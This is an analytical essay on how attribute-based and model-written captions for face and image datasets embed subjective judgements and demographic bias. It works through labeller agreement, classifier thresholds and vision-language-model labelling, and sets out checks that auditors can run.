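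That percentage refers to variation between words. If a word appears mostly with men in the data, the model usually associates it with men too. Nobody retrained a model on balanced data, so the percentage does not show that balancing would remove 60 to 70% of the bias. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of a later, larger LAION dataset, yet the line fitted them about as well, so the figures may partly reflect associations common to the whole web. The test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

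### When a model writes the training captions

*From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared COCO's human captions with three kinds of enriched caption for the same pictures. Enriched captions are longer ones that a model wrote or rewrote. ShareGPT4V captions come from GPT-4 Vision. FuseCap runs several vision models, such as an object detector, and has ChatGPT combine their outputs with the original caption. CapsFusion has ChatGPT merge the original caption with one from a smaller model.

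| Captions | Average length (tokens) | Objects mentioned | Wrong gender | Captions with an absent object | Gap between men and women in objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (COCO) | 11.3 | 42.6% | 0% | 0% | 7.0 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 44.6% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 7.6 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 59.4% | 3.2% | 9.2% | 9.9 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 61.7% | 2.5% | 20.7% | 24.9 |

The enriched captions mention more of what is in the picture, but they also contain more errors. This is partly because they are longer, and a caption of 166 tokens has many more chances to name something that isn't there. Only 5.7% of the individual objects that ShareGPT4V mentions are absent from the picture. The gap in the last column, which is the average difference in percentage points between how often captions mention an object in men's pictures and in women's, is harder to explain. ShareGPT4V mentions handbags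 far more reliably when the picture shows a man, which closely resembles the human habit of remarking on whatever seems unusual.

FuseCap is the closest of the three to an attribute-based pipeline, but its results give little support to the claim that such pipelines reduce subjective judgement. Its captions contain fewer invented objects than ShareGPT4V's and treat men and women more evenly, but they have the highest rate of gender errors.

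Hirota and colleagues then trained the same captioning model on each set. The models mostly reproduced the faults in their training captions, and often made them worse. The model trained on FuseCap captions got gender wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the one trained on human captions. Generated images may be less of a problem than generated captions. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) found no consistent increase in bias as generated images gradually replaced real ones in the training data.

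Asking the captioning model to be objective helps with some of this. Girrbach and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each person in LAION-400M and told it to avoid subjective or emotional details. Crime-related words appeared in only 0.1 to 0.3% of the new captions, and the tone was much more positive than in the alt-text. But these words were still nearly three times as common for men as for women, and twice as common for people labelled Middle Eastern as for those labelled white. Some of these differences will come from what the pictures show.

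Switching to a different captioning model may not help either, because models share many biases. *Hide and Seek* (2026) estimated how particular objects affect the gender words in captions from ten models. A tie pushed nine of them towards masculine words, and a cake pushed seven towards feminine ones.

Some developers then have a language model rewrite the captions. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes using a small language model to reword captions for Facebook and Instagram videos, with a prompt asking it to make them vivid. A model that works from the caption alone cannot check new details against the video, so any it adds are guesses. *TextTeacher* (2026), which uses captions to train image models, warns that bias passed on through this training may be difficult to detect and audit.

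An auditor can make the audit easier by asking the developer to keep the original text of every caption, the name of the model that rewrote it, and the prompt used. The auditor can then run the same word counts on both versions to see which differences between groups came from the original writers and which came from the rewriting.

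## Finding the judgements inside an attribute-based pipeline

An attribute-based pipeline has six steps, and people make decisions in all of them. They choose the attributes, label example faces, train a classifier to reproduce the labels, and set the probability above which a label counts. Then they filter out images they don't want and turn the remaining labels into sentences. The finished caption doesn't show these decisions, so an auditor has to examine each step.

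The main example is FaceCaption-15M, a dataset of more than 15 million faces with automatic captions. Dai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *15M Multimodal Facial Image-Text Dataset*, call its attributes "generic" and its captions "devoid of bias". Nasir, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Text2FaceGAN*, had already explained the reasoning behind such statements. They used a fixed algorithm to turn CelebA's labels into captions, and said this kept the captions "free from the bias due to the subjective nature" of human-written ones.

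### Early detect-then-write systems

The design goes back to at least 2011. Bernardi and colleagues describe a system from that year by Kulkarni and colleagues that detected objects, their attributes and their relative positions, then joined the results into a sentence using a language model built from Wikipedia text. Another 2011 system, by Yang and colleagues, chose the verbs that went best with the detected objects in Gigaword, a large collection of news text. If it detected a person and a horse, for example, it could choose "riding" based on the news text, even if nobody in the picture was riding.

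Facebook (2016) used a simpler version in its automatic alt text, which produced lists such as "Image may contain three people, smiling, outdoors." Its engineers tried printing a confidence level beside each concept, but settled on a plain list of people, objects and scenes, in that order. The words "may contain" still indicated that the list could be wrong, whereas FaceCaption-15M's captions have no such warning.

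### Choosing the vocabulary

Dai and colleagues write that they designed 40 attributes for FaceCaption-15M. HumanCaption-10M, a second dataset from the same group, also uses 40. *HumanVLM* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists them, and their names are identical to those of CelebA's 40 attributes. So a list that other researchers made for celebrity photographs in 2015 determines what millions of newer captions can mention about a face.

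*Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) sorts the 40 attributes on the list by how much they depend on the observer. It classes ten as subjective, including "Big Nose", "Oval Face" and "Attractive"; 14 as semi-subjective, such as "Young" and "Chubby"; and the other 16 as objective, such as eyeglasses. This sorting is itself a judgement, but calling the whole list generic is hard to defend.

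Developers also group the attributes, which can add further opinions. *CelebV-Text* (2023), a dataset of face videos with descriptions, puts "young" and "male" in a group called "elementary" along with "blurry", which describes the photograph. Nasir and colleagues grouped attributes by the question each one answers, and listed young, attractive, smiling, pale skin, rosy cheeks and heavy makeup under "What are the attributes that enhance the appearance?" This grouping makes pale skin a compliment, when it might otherwise have passed as a neutral observation.

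A different vocabulary can avoid some of these problems. In *A Novel FACS-Aligned Anatomical Text Description Paradigm for Fine-Grained Facial Behavior Synthesis*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks expressions down into muscle movements. They note that the label "sad" covers melancholy, distress and suppressed emotion. Their text instead describes details such as which way the corners of the mouth move. This vocabulary has no words for beauty, age or gender. But it leaves out most of what a blind reader would want to know about a stranger, so it suits a dataset for generating expressions better than a general captioning system.

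### Labelling faces and training the classifier

Labellers then mark each attribute as present or absent on example faces. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) reports that a professional labelling company did this for CelebA. Park and He found little documentation of who the labellers were, how they settled ambiguous cases or how consistently they applied the categories. The yes-or-no format also requires judgement, because someone has to decide how large a nose must be to count as big.

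The classifier learns to predict what the labellers would have marked. Developers usually judge it by accuracy, the share of its answers that match the labels, and sometimes use accuracy to choose the vocabulary too. For *UniF²ace*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on CelebV-HQ, a set of celebrity video clips labelled for 83 attributes. They kept 29 appearance attributes with accuracies over 93%, ten actions over 87% and seven emotions over 80%.

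This rule favours attributes the classifier can reproduce, which may not be the ones a caption needs. It also favours rare attributes. If 5% of faces wear a hat, a classifier that always answers "no hat" is 95% accurate and passes without ever detecting a hat. An auditor should therefore check what share of the faces with an attribute the classifier finds, and how that share differs between groups.

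### Setting the threshold

The classifier returns a probability for each attribute of each face. Dai and colleagues kept only labels with a probability above 0.85, and then only images with more than five such labels. They present the first rule as a way to make the annotations more reliable.

In an invented example, the photograph shows a smiling woman in her fifties, and the classifier returns these probabilities. All other attributes score below 0.80.

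| Attribute | Probability | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.99 | kept | kept |
| No Beard | 0.99 | kept | kept |
| Smiling | 0.96 | kept | kept |
| Gray Hair | 0.91 | kept | kept |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 0.90 | kept | kept |
| Wearing Earrings | 0.88 | kept | kept |
| Bags Under Eyes | 0.84 | dropped | kept |
| Big Nose | 0.81 | dropped | kept |
| Attractive | 0.35 | dropped | dropped |
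| Male | 0.04 | dropped | dropped |

At 0.85, six labels remain, just enough to keep the image. A template that skips "No Beard" for women might produce "She has gray hair and is smiling with her mouth slightly open. She is wearing glasses and earrings."

At 0.80, the caption becomes: "She has gray hair, a big nose and bags under her eyes. She is smiling with her mouth slightly open, and she is wearing glasses and earrings."

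The photograph and the classifier are the same in both cases, but lowering the threshold by 0.05 adds two unflattering remarks. Raising it to 0.90 would leave four labels, and the dataset would no longer record the woman.

The probabilities also don't measure the size of her nose. If the classifier is well calibrated, 0.81 means that labellers would have marked "Big Nose" on 81 of every 100 faces with that score. Multiplying the six probabilities above 0.85 gives 0.68, so even the stricter caption has roughly a one in three chance of containing at least one label that the labellers would have rejected. With all eight labels, the chance that every one matches falls to 0.46. (Multiplying treats the labels as independent, which they aren't, so these figures are rough.)

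A high threshold helps with subjective judgements. When labellers disagree about similar faces, a calibrated classifier will seldom give a probability near 1, so the labels that pass the threshold tend to be the ones labellers agreed on, though their agreement may reflect only a shared taste. But using a single threshold means treating a wrong "Eyeglasses" and a wrong "Male" as equally serious. Facebook's practice of setting stricter thresholds for sensitive concepts makes more sense.

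The pronoun needs its own check because CelebA's list has "Male" but no "Female", so a template has to infer "she" from the absence of "Male". If "Male" scored 0.70, it would fall below the threshold, and a template without this check would write "she" about someone the classifier rated as more likely male than female.

### Filtering images and labels

Dai and colleagues began with LAION-Face, a collection of about 50 million image-text pairs from the web, and could still download about three quarters of it. Software found faces in about 37 million images. Requiring a face larger than 128 by 128 pixels and a detection confidence above 0.98 left 23 million. The rule requiring more than five labels, each scored above 0.85, cut this to 15 million, removing about a third of the faces that had passed the quality checks.

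The rule may discard images of some groups more often than others. Park and He found that "Heavy Makeup" and "Wearing Lipstick" have a correlation of 0.80 in CelebA, the strongest positive correlation between any two of the attributes they compared. A woman wearing makeup can therefore get both of these labels for nearly the same fact, plus "No Beard", while a woman without makeup gets only "No Beard" of the three. An auditor could check whether this matters by comparing the share of each group's images that the rule discards. The comparison would also show whether the classifier is less confident about faces unlike those it was trained on.

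For HumanCaption-10M, the developers applied the same two rules and combined the facial description with a caption of the whole image from the vision-language model Qwen-VL. They then searched for and removed cases where the model had refused to describe a picture, and they attribute these refusals to its safety mechanisms. Refusals are useless as training captions, but if the model refuses more often for some groups of people, removing these cases will also remove more pictures of those groups.

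Developers can also filter individual labels. In *Improving face generation quality and prompt following with synthetic captions*, Tarasiou, Moschoglou and colleagues (2024) ran a classifier for the same 40 attributes on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr. More than 90% of the faces it marked "attractive" were women, and it marked more than 80% of those women as wearing makeup. To stop their image generator from linking attractiveness with makeup, they randomly dropped the "attractive" label in 80% of the cases where both labels appeared.

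Suppose the classifier marks 1,000 faces as attractive, of whom 900 are women and 720 of the women wear makeup. Dropping the label at random from 80% of the 720 removes 576 labels and leaves 144. The share of the women labelled attractive who wear makeup falls from 80% to 44%, as intended. If none of the men wear makeup, women still make up 324 of the 424 faces that keep the label, or 76%. The classifier still marks the same faces as attractive, and which of the 720 women in makeup the captions call attractive is now random.

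### Turning the list into prose

Nasir and colleagues used only templates. Their algorithm starts a sentence with "He sports a", adds "goatee", and then "and mustache" if that label is present. The captions are stiff, but the developers wrote every word, so an auditor can read every possible sentence in the code.

Dai and colleagues also began with a grammar that produces short sentences, then had a language model, Qwen-7B-Chat, rewrite them. They trained one model on the original sentences and another on the rewritten ones, and tested how often each could find the right face from a description. On one test set, the first model ranked the right face among its top five results 38.6% of the time, and the second did so 50.0% of the time.

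But rewriting can change the meaning. One sample caption from FaceCaption-15M describes a man as having a "small mouth" and "sunken" eyes, and neither is among the 40 attributes. The most likely sources are "Mouth Slightly Open" and "Bags Under Eyes". The caption also mentions that he has no receding hairline, which few people would include when describing a photograph.

Haque, Labiba and Akter (2023), in *FaceGemma*, used the language model Llama 3 to write descriptions of 2,000 CelebA faces from their labels and human captions, then trained a vision-language model on the descriptions. The prompt told Llama to leave out absent attributes and join the present ones with "and". The sample descriptions still add opinions. One woman has a "radiant appearance", and a smiling man exudes "a sense of warmth and friendliness". Another man is young and attractive "despite having bags under the eyes".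 All the attributes in that description are on CelebA's list, but "despite" presents the bags under his eyes as a flaw.

Stricter prompts don't fully solve this. Tarasiou and colleagues told their language model, Vicuna, to use synonyms but not to elaborate or add information. They rejected the smaller version of the model because it often invented details. The larger one still gave a man "a Cheshire Cat grin" and a "carefree appearance".

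Their treatment of age shows a different problem. They consider an exact predicted age misleading, so they randomly give Vicuna either an age bracket, a stage such as "young adult", or the predicted number shifted up or down by as much as a fifteenth. In the last case, a prediction of 45 can become anything from 42 to 48. The captions then contain phrases such as "a 31-year-old Asian female", which look precise even though the number is partly random.

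### When a vision-language model takes over several steps

Since 2025, developers have increasingly given parts of this work to general vision-language models. *Face-MakeUp* (2025) uses FaceCaption-15M to help select its images, but has Qwen2-VL write captions directly from the pictures. *Focal-RegionFace* (2026) prompts GPT-4o to act as an attribute expert and describe selected regions of a face. The vocabulary is also less stable when a model picks its own attributes. When *Visual Input and Its Framing Affect Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions* gave models images along with the names of animal breeds and foods, they generally used more physical terms for the animals and fewer sensory terms for the foods than when given the names alone.

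Li and colleagues keep a list of attributes but use it as a check. GPT-4o first describes the face, classifiers then label it, and GPT-4o writes a final caption from both. In one example, the labels correct the gender in the first caption, so the developers have decided that the classifier's label for perceived gender should override GPT-4o's description. The labels don't remove opinions, however. One sample description of a woman in a headscarf mentions her "elegance", "sophistication" and "natural beauty", while one of a grey-haired man mentions "gravity and focus". Two samples can't establish a group bias, but the word counts from the previous section could test for one across all 130,000 captions.

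### What the list cannot say

CelebA's attribute list includes "Pale Skin", "Straight Hair" and "Wavy Hair", but it has no labels for dark skin, curly hair, braids, wheelchairs, hearing aids or scars. The closest label for a headscarf is "Wearing Hat". As with the tags on the suffragists' march, a caption built from this list can be accurate and still leave out what matters most.

Captioning models without an attribute list also describe people in a limited range of ways. Van Miltenburg (2020), in *How do image description systems describe people*, grouped the modifiers that people use to describe others into 40 kinds, such as height, mood and hair colour. (These are unrelated to CelebA's 40 attributes.) He then looked for them in the output of nine captioning models from 2016 and 2017, all trained on COCO and tested on the same 40,504 images.

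No model used more than 13 kinds, and seven of the nine used three to five. The paper's abstract gives the number of unused kinds as 27, but its results list 14 in use, which would leave 26. The models also used a narrow range of words within each kind. Human writers used 48 words for a person's build, while the models used "big", "small" and "tiny".

The models also applied those few kinds unevenly. They used words for attractiveness almost only for women and children, mentioned hair colour only for women, and marked ethnicity only for Asian people. Van Miltenburg calls the statistics preliminary, and a single person built the categories. Current models have much larger vocabularies, so the counts don't describe them. The method still works, but an auditor has to analyse thousands of captions to find what a free captioning model leaves out, whereas the omissions in an attribute-based pipeline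 can be found by reading a one-page attribute list.

### What an auditor can inspect and change

The best argument for attribute-based pipelines is that people can find and change the judgements inside them. An auditor can compare the 40 attributes with the sample specification before processing any images, and remove "Attractive", "Young" and "Male". Tarasiou and colleagues could find the link between attractiveness and makeup by counting labels, and could then change one rule without retraining the classifier.

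Even if a pipeline deletes the "Male" label, the remaining attributes can still reveal perceived gender. Park and He report a correlation of -0.79 between "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male".

The benefits also depend on what the developers keep. An auditor should ask for the following records.

| Step | Record to request | Check to run |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The full list, with the source of each entry | Mark entries that the specification counts as faults, and list what is missing |
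| Labelling | Instructions, number of labellers and their separate answers | Measure agreement for each attribute |
| Classifier | Training data and results for each attribute | Compare the share of true cases it finds in each group |
| Threshold | All the probabilities, including those of dropped labels | Rewrite a sample of captions at 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 |
| Filtering | Discarded images and labels, with the reason | Compare discard rates between groups |
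| Prose | Template text, prompt, model version and final caption | List every descriptive word that has no matching label |

The last check takes the least work, because a script can compare the two versions of each caption. It will flag "radiant" and "despite", along with many harmless synonyms that a person has to filter out.

Some developers have people check the model's output. For *HumaniBench* (2025), a test set for vision-language models, GPT-4o wrote captions and labels for visible social attributes, and trained annotators could change, blank out or reject any of them. The caption prompt included an instruction to state uncertainty instead of guessing.

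Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *FaceLLM*, did nearly the opposite. They gave ChatGPT 10,954 face images with gender, ethnicity and age labels, and asked it for "objective and detailed descriptions". They told it not to decline and not to mention that its answer drew on the labels. Then they removed the labels from the stored questions. In one answer, ChatGPT justifies a boy's ethnicity label by the shape of his nose and eyes, but also refers to "the ethnic identification provided", which reveals that it was given the label. A model trained on these 87,632 question-answer pairs learns to present supplied labels as if they were visible in the face. An auditor who receives only the finished dataset cannot tell which parts of an answer came from the image.

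## Testing whether attribute labels are objective

An attribute label can be called objective only if different people give the same face the same label and hold every group to the same standard. Agreement alone is not enough, because labellers can share a double standard. For example, two labellers agree perfectly if they both mark a man of 50 as "Young" and a woman of 50 as not "Young".

### Agreement beyond chance

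The simplest way to measure agreement is to count the faces that two people label the same way, but this makes rare labels look more reliable than they are. If two people each pick 30 of 1,000 faces at random and call them bald, they will agree on about 942 faces, because both label almost every face "not bald".

Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

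A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA faces for all 40 attributes. The two agreed about "Bald" on 98.2% of the faces.

Kappa also depends on the share of faces each person called bald, which the paper does not give. This calculation assumes 3%, which is about the share that CelebA's own labels mark as bald (306 of 10,136) in another set of images the paper examines. The chance that both people say "bald" is then 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, and the chance that both say "not bald" is 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.9418, so kappa is (0.982 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.69.

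The 98.2% agreement falls to 0.69 after correcting for chance because the two people agreed much less often on which faces were bald. If each person marked 30 faces as bald and they differed on 18, then they both marked 21, and each marked nine that the other did not. They agreed on only 21 of the 39 faces that at least one of them called bald.

Kappa depends heavily on this assumption. With the same 18 disagreements, it would be 0.54 if each person had marked 2% of the faces as bald and 0.96 if each had marked half.

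### How consistent CelebA's attributes are

Pipelines such as FaceCaption-15M also use CelebA's 40 attributes as their vocabulary, so the attributes' reliability matters beyond CelebA. Wu and colleagues' two labellers reached 95% agreement on only 12 of the 40. The table below converts some of the disagreements into kappas, again assuming that both labellers used each label as often as CelebA does.

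The last column comes from a different check. CelebA contains many copies of the same picture that differ in, for example, brightness. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 such pairs, whose labels should be identical, and divided the number of contradictions by the number that random labelling would produce. This ratio amounts to one minus kappa, so the table reports kappa.

| Attribute | Share of faces CelebA marks | Disagreements per 1,000 faces | Kappa between two people (estimate) | Kappa between copies of a picture |
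|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 4.7% | 3 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Male | 44% | 23 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| Smiling | 50% | 141 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Bald | 3.0% | 18 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Young | 74% | 169 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Attractive | 56% | 377 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Chubby | 7.0% | 110 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| High Cheekbones | 47% | 512 | −0.03 | 0.86 |

Raw agreement is misleading for rare labels such as "Chubby". The two people agreed on it more often than on "Smiling", but most of that agreement came from faces that neither would have called chubby. The estimates for rare labels are rough, but kappa for "Chubby" would still reach only 0.54 if both people marked twice as many faces chubby as CelebA does.

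"High Cheekbones" has the strangest result. Two outsiders disagreed on 512 of 1,000 faces, about as often as coin tosses would, yet CelebA's labels differ on only 343 of the 5,068 duplicate pairs. The same worker may have labelled both copies, and the labellers may also have followed a rule that outsiders don't know. Park and He report a correlation of 0.68 between "High Cheekbones" and "Smiling", so the labellers may often have marked cheeks raised by a smile.

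For "Pale Skin", the assumption behind the table fails. CelebA marks about 5% of faces as pale. The two people disagreed on 237 of 1,000 faces, so at least one of them must have marked 119 or more as pale, over twice CelebA's rate, and can't have been using CelebA's idea of pale skin.

A sentence defining the label more clearly would settle some disagreements. All three disputes over "Eyeglasses" concerned glasses pushed up onto the person's head, and most of the 14 over "Wearing Hat" concerned scarves, visors and similar head coverings. "Attractive" would still be subjective with a more detailed definition, because the definition would only tell labellers whose taste to follow.

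### Labels that people agree on can still be wrong

Wu and colleagues then checked CelebA's labels for the 12 consistent attributes. For each attribute, they took at least 500 faces labelled as having it and at least 500 labelled as not having it. Two people relabelled these faces and resolved their disagreements.

| CelebA's label | Share that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Goatee = true | 57.4% |
| Wearing Necklace = true | 55.8% |
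| Bald = true | 43.4% |
| No Beard = false | 39.2% |
| Mouth Slightly Open = false | 20.9% |
| Male = true | 4.2% |
| Eyeglasses = true | 3.0% |
| Bald = false | 0.4% |

Some of these labels may only look wrong because the two people saw cropped faces, while the original labellers may have seen whole photographs, where a necklace is easier to spot. Cropping can't explain the errors for "Bald". Over 40% of the faces labelled bald in CelebA are not bald, so the true share of bald faces is probably nearer 2% than 3%, which would put the kappa for that label nearer 0.54 than 0.69.

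The researchers corrected one attribute, "Mouth Slightly Open", across the dataset, partly by hand and partly with classifiers. The share of faces with the label rose from 48% to 63%. Classifiers trained on the original labels matched about 94% of the original test labels, but only 85 to 86% of the corrected ones. When the researchers mapped which parts of the picture influenced one of these classifiers, they saw no particular focus on the mouth, but they saw a clear focus there after training on corrected labels. A classifier can therefore score 94% partly by reproducing errors in the labels.

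In 797 pictures, nobody could tell whether the mouth was open, for example because the person was holding a microphone in front of it. Wu and colleagues propose a third value for such cases, "information not visible". Without it, a labeller has to guess or answer "no", and the dataset then records that the feature is absent. This matters for captions because some pipelines also write sentences about absent features.

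### Leaving out the hard faces

Agreement also depends on which faces people are asked to label. In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) built a dataset of 3.3 million faces by training classifiers on the labels of two older datasets, CelebA and Labelled Faces in the Wild (LFW). They left a label undefined when the classifier was not confident enough about it, which happened for about a fifth of all labels. For each attribute, three people then labelled 50 faces with it and 50 without it.

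The MAAD-Face evaluators' answers matched the dataset's "Attractive" labels on every face, but they saw only faces on which the classifier was confident, and people usually agree on clear cases. When Wu and colleagues used randomly chosen faces, the same word produced 377 disagreements per 1,000, so the MAAD-Face result is not good evidence that attractiveness is objective. A pipeline with a high confidence threshold can show excellent agreement because it has dropped the faces that people would disagree about. An auditor should test agreement on a random sample taken before any threshold is applied.

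Terhörst and colleagues ran the same check on the older datasets. Their evaluators agreed with 85% of CelebA's labels and 72% of LFW's. In LFW, most of the faces marked "attractive man" were women.

Faces near a cut-off also make measurement less reliable. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained image generators on CelebA and used a classifier to compare how often each attribute appeared in generated and real pictures. The smallest average difference was 0.7 percentage points for attributes with a fairly clean split between present and absent, and 3.3 points for attributes that lie on a spectrum. When an attribute lies on a spectrum, many faces score near the classifier's cut-off, so a slight shift in the scores moves many of them across it. Some of the difference may be real, since generated faces aren't the same as real ones, but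 a figure such as "30% of these people have big noses" depends partly on the classifier.

### Perceived race and gender

In the LAION-400M audit's check of its race labels, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.654 and with the classifier at an average kappa of 0.638. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that perceived race is substantially subjective.

The classifier's labels are therefore about as reliable as a second person's, which is a modest standard. People often disagreed over who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian, so any rate calculated for those groups is less certain than the same rate for Black people, for example. Girrbach and colleagues note that other studies report lower agreement, and they attribute their higher figure to choosing the pictures by the classifier's labels.

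Gender labels look much more reliable. In the same test, the classifier never labelled someone male when the human labeller chose female, or the reverse. They disagreed when the human labeller answered "unclear" and the classifier still chose a gender, sometimes based on the clothes of someone mostly hidden from view. The two people in Wu and colleagues' study also agreed on the "Male" attribute for 977 of 1,000 faces.

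But this agreement is about a perceived label, which can still be wrong about the person, so using "man" without a source counts as a fault in the sample specification.

### Skin tone

Skin tone might seem safer to record than race, because it is visible and a labeller can compare it with a printed scale. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) tested this with the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*. The COCO audit instead used the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors developed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and which critics say leans towards lighter skin.

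The researchers photographed 19 people who together covered the whole Monk scale, in different poses and lighting. Ellis Monk, who created the scale, approved a reference label for each person. Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States then labelled the 19 people from well-lit pictures. About a week later they labelled them again from pictures with more difficult lighting. (The team had tried dermatologists in a pilot, but they tended to judge the skin under people's clothes, which the pictures didn't show.)

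Photographers within each country labelled consistently, but answers differed significantly between countries on three pictures. For these, photographers in India tended to choose steps 3 to 5, and those in the United States steps 5 to 7. Testing a few dozen pictures at the usual 5% threshold would produce a couple of significant differences by chance, and the paper calls the result suggestive. The larger part of the study, with trained crowdworkers in five regions, also found systematic differences between regions.

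The paper's other main finding, which is more encouraging, is that trained annotators could reliably match Monk's own labels, even in poor lighting. The test was fairly lenient, since it counted the annotators' median answer as a match if it fell within one step of his. For someone in the middle of the scale, three of the ten possible answers would count.

Schumann and colleagues recommend using annotators from several regions and collecting more labels per picture than usual. A dataset labelled entirely in one country will reflect that country's idea of where "medium" skin tone begins. Measuring skin tone from the pixels isn't a reliable alternative, because the result changes with the lighting.

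### Vision-language models as labellers

Cost gives developers a strong reason to use a model for labelling. According to *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, labelling 1,000 faces with 40 labels each costs $530 to $2,420 through commercial human labelling services and about $4 with a vision-language model on a rented processor.

In the study, the model LLaVA-NeXT answered a yes-or-no question about each of CelebA's 40 attributes for 1,000 faces. Its answers matched CelebA's labels 79.5% of the time. They matched on 986 faces for "Male", 591 for "Attractive" and only 226 for "Pale Skin". If CelebA marked about 5% of these faces as pale, the model must have labelled more than 700 of them pale.

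Two reviewers then relabelled the disputed cases, and the study took a majority vote among the model, CelebA and the reviewers. The model matched the majority on 89.1% of labels, which the paper presents as support for replacing some human labelling. But the reviewers looked only at disputes, so any label the model and CelebA agreed on counted as correct. If the reviewers had tossed a coin for each dispute, the model would have matched the majority on about 90%. The reviewers agreed more often with the model on 20 attributes and with CelebA on the other 20, so the vote is no reason to prefer either set of labels.

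An average over all faces also hides differences between groups. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, asked several models to choose one of seven race labels for 1,988 faces from FairFace, a dataset with balanced numbers of each racial group. They used both a tight crop of the face and a looser one with some background. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched FairFace's labels for two widely used open models. Random guessing would score about 14%.

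| FairFace label | Qwen2.5-VL, tight crop | Qwen2.5-VL, loose crop | InternVL2.5, tight crop | InternVL2.5, loose crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 89 | 87 | 91 | 92 |
| Black | 88 | 87 | 93 | 90 |
| White | 87 | 84 | 82 | 80 |
| Indian | 71 | 76 | 52 | 70 |
| Middle Eastern | 49 | 54 | 45 | 58 |
| Southeast Asian | 36 | 51 | 19 | 42 |
| Latino | 21 | 39 | 50 | 54 |
| All | 63 | 68 | 62 | 69 |

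FairFace's labels record perceived race, so these figures measure agreement with other observers. The models score low on groups that people also find hard to tell apart, but they make different mistakes from one another. LaViDa-Dream labelled 84% of the Southeast Asian faces East Asian. LaViDa-LLaDA, which has the same image encoder and training method but a different language model, labelled 42% of them East Asian and 32% Indian. Auditing the same dataset with these two models would therefore give different racial breakdowns.

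The looser crop also improved most scores, which suggests that the models infer race partly from clothes, hair or the setting. Garcia and colleagues had shown their human labellers only the cropped person to prevent this. The looser crop also improved the gender labels of MMaDA, one of the weaker models, from 69% to 94% correct for women and from 92% to 94% for men.

These are small models of about seven or eight billion parameters, and the best current models may do better. An auditor can check any model with little effort by labeling the same faces in two crops and comparing the results for each group.

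Requiring several models to agree, as Girrbach and colleagues did, removes the random mistakes of single models but not the mistakes that all of them make. It also discards ambiguous faces, which probably come more often from some groups than from others.

### Descriptions that change with the picture

A model that writes its own list of attributes, instead of answering questions from a fixed list, may also choose different attributes when it sees a picture. *Visual Input and Its Framing Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in seven vision-language models, using pictures that all seven had identified correctly. The prompts asked for adjectives that describe a cat breed, dog breed or type of food in general, so the picture should not have changed the answer.

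When a picture was shown instead of just the name, the share of physical terms among the most common adjectives for animals rose from 16.7% to 32.8%. For food, the share of terms about taste, texture and other sensations fell from 83.6% to 73.2%.

The adjectives also depended on how the picture was taken. The researchers compared close views of the subject with wider scenes, such as a dog being walked or a dish on a crowded table. The adjectives differed significantly in 87 of the 210 combinations of model and animal breed (41.4%), and in 40 of the 56 combinations of model and food (71.4%). Chance alone would produce a significant difference in about 5% of combinations.

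The study tested only animals and food. It warns that similar shifts could matter more in pictures of people, but has no evidence of how large they would be. Atabuzzaman and Thomas come closer to testing this for people with their two crops, though they used a fixed list of labels. If a captioning model describes a nurse by her looks in a portrait and by her work in a ward, and a dataset contains more portraits of women than of men, the captions will describe women by their looks more often, even though the model describes men and women the same way within each type of picture.

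### Whether one label applies one standard

Agreement tests can't detect a prejudice that all the labellers share. To find one, an auditor has to compare how the same features affect a label in different groups. Park and He did this for CelebA's "Attractive" label, using all the dataset's pictures.

They first sorted the other 39 attributes into seven bundles that tend to occur together. The largest, called "youthful" here, contains attributes such as "Young", "Smiling", "Heavy Makeup", "Wearing Lipstick" and "Wavy Hair". The second largest, called "ageing" here, contains signs of ageing, facial hair and body size, such as "Gray Hair", "Receding Hairline", "Mustache" and "Double Chin", as well as "Eyeglasses", "Wearing Necktie" and "Male". They then assigned each picture to the bundle whose attributes it had the largest share of.

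Next they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds that a face has the "Attractive" label. (The odds are the chance of getting the label divided by the chance of not getting it, so a 75% chance means odds of 3.) The regression adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds:

log odds = 1.08 + effect of the bundle − 2.01 if labelled male + extra effect of the bundle if labelled male

The last term, called an interaction, would be about zero if the labellers had penalised the ageing bundle equally in men and women. Park and He estimate it at 2.57.

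| Faces labelled | Youthful bundle | Ageing bundle | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 1.08, or a 75% chance | 1.08 − 3.85 = −2.77, or 6% | divided by 47 |
| Male | 1.08 − 2.01 = −0.93, or 28% | 1.08 − 2.01 − 3.85 + 2.57 = −2.21, or 10% | divided by 3.6 |

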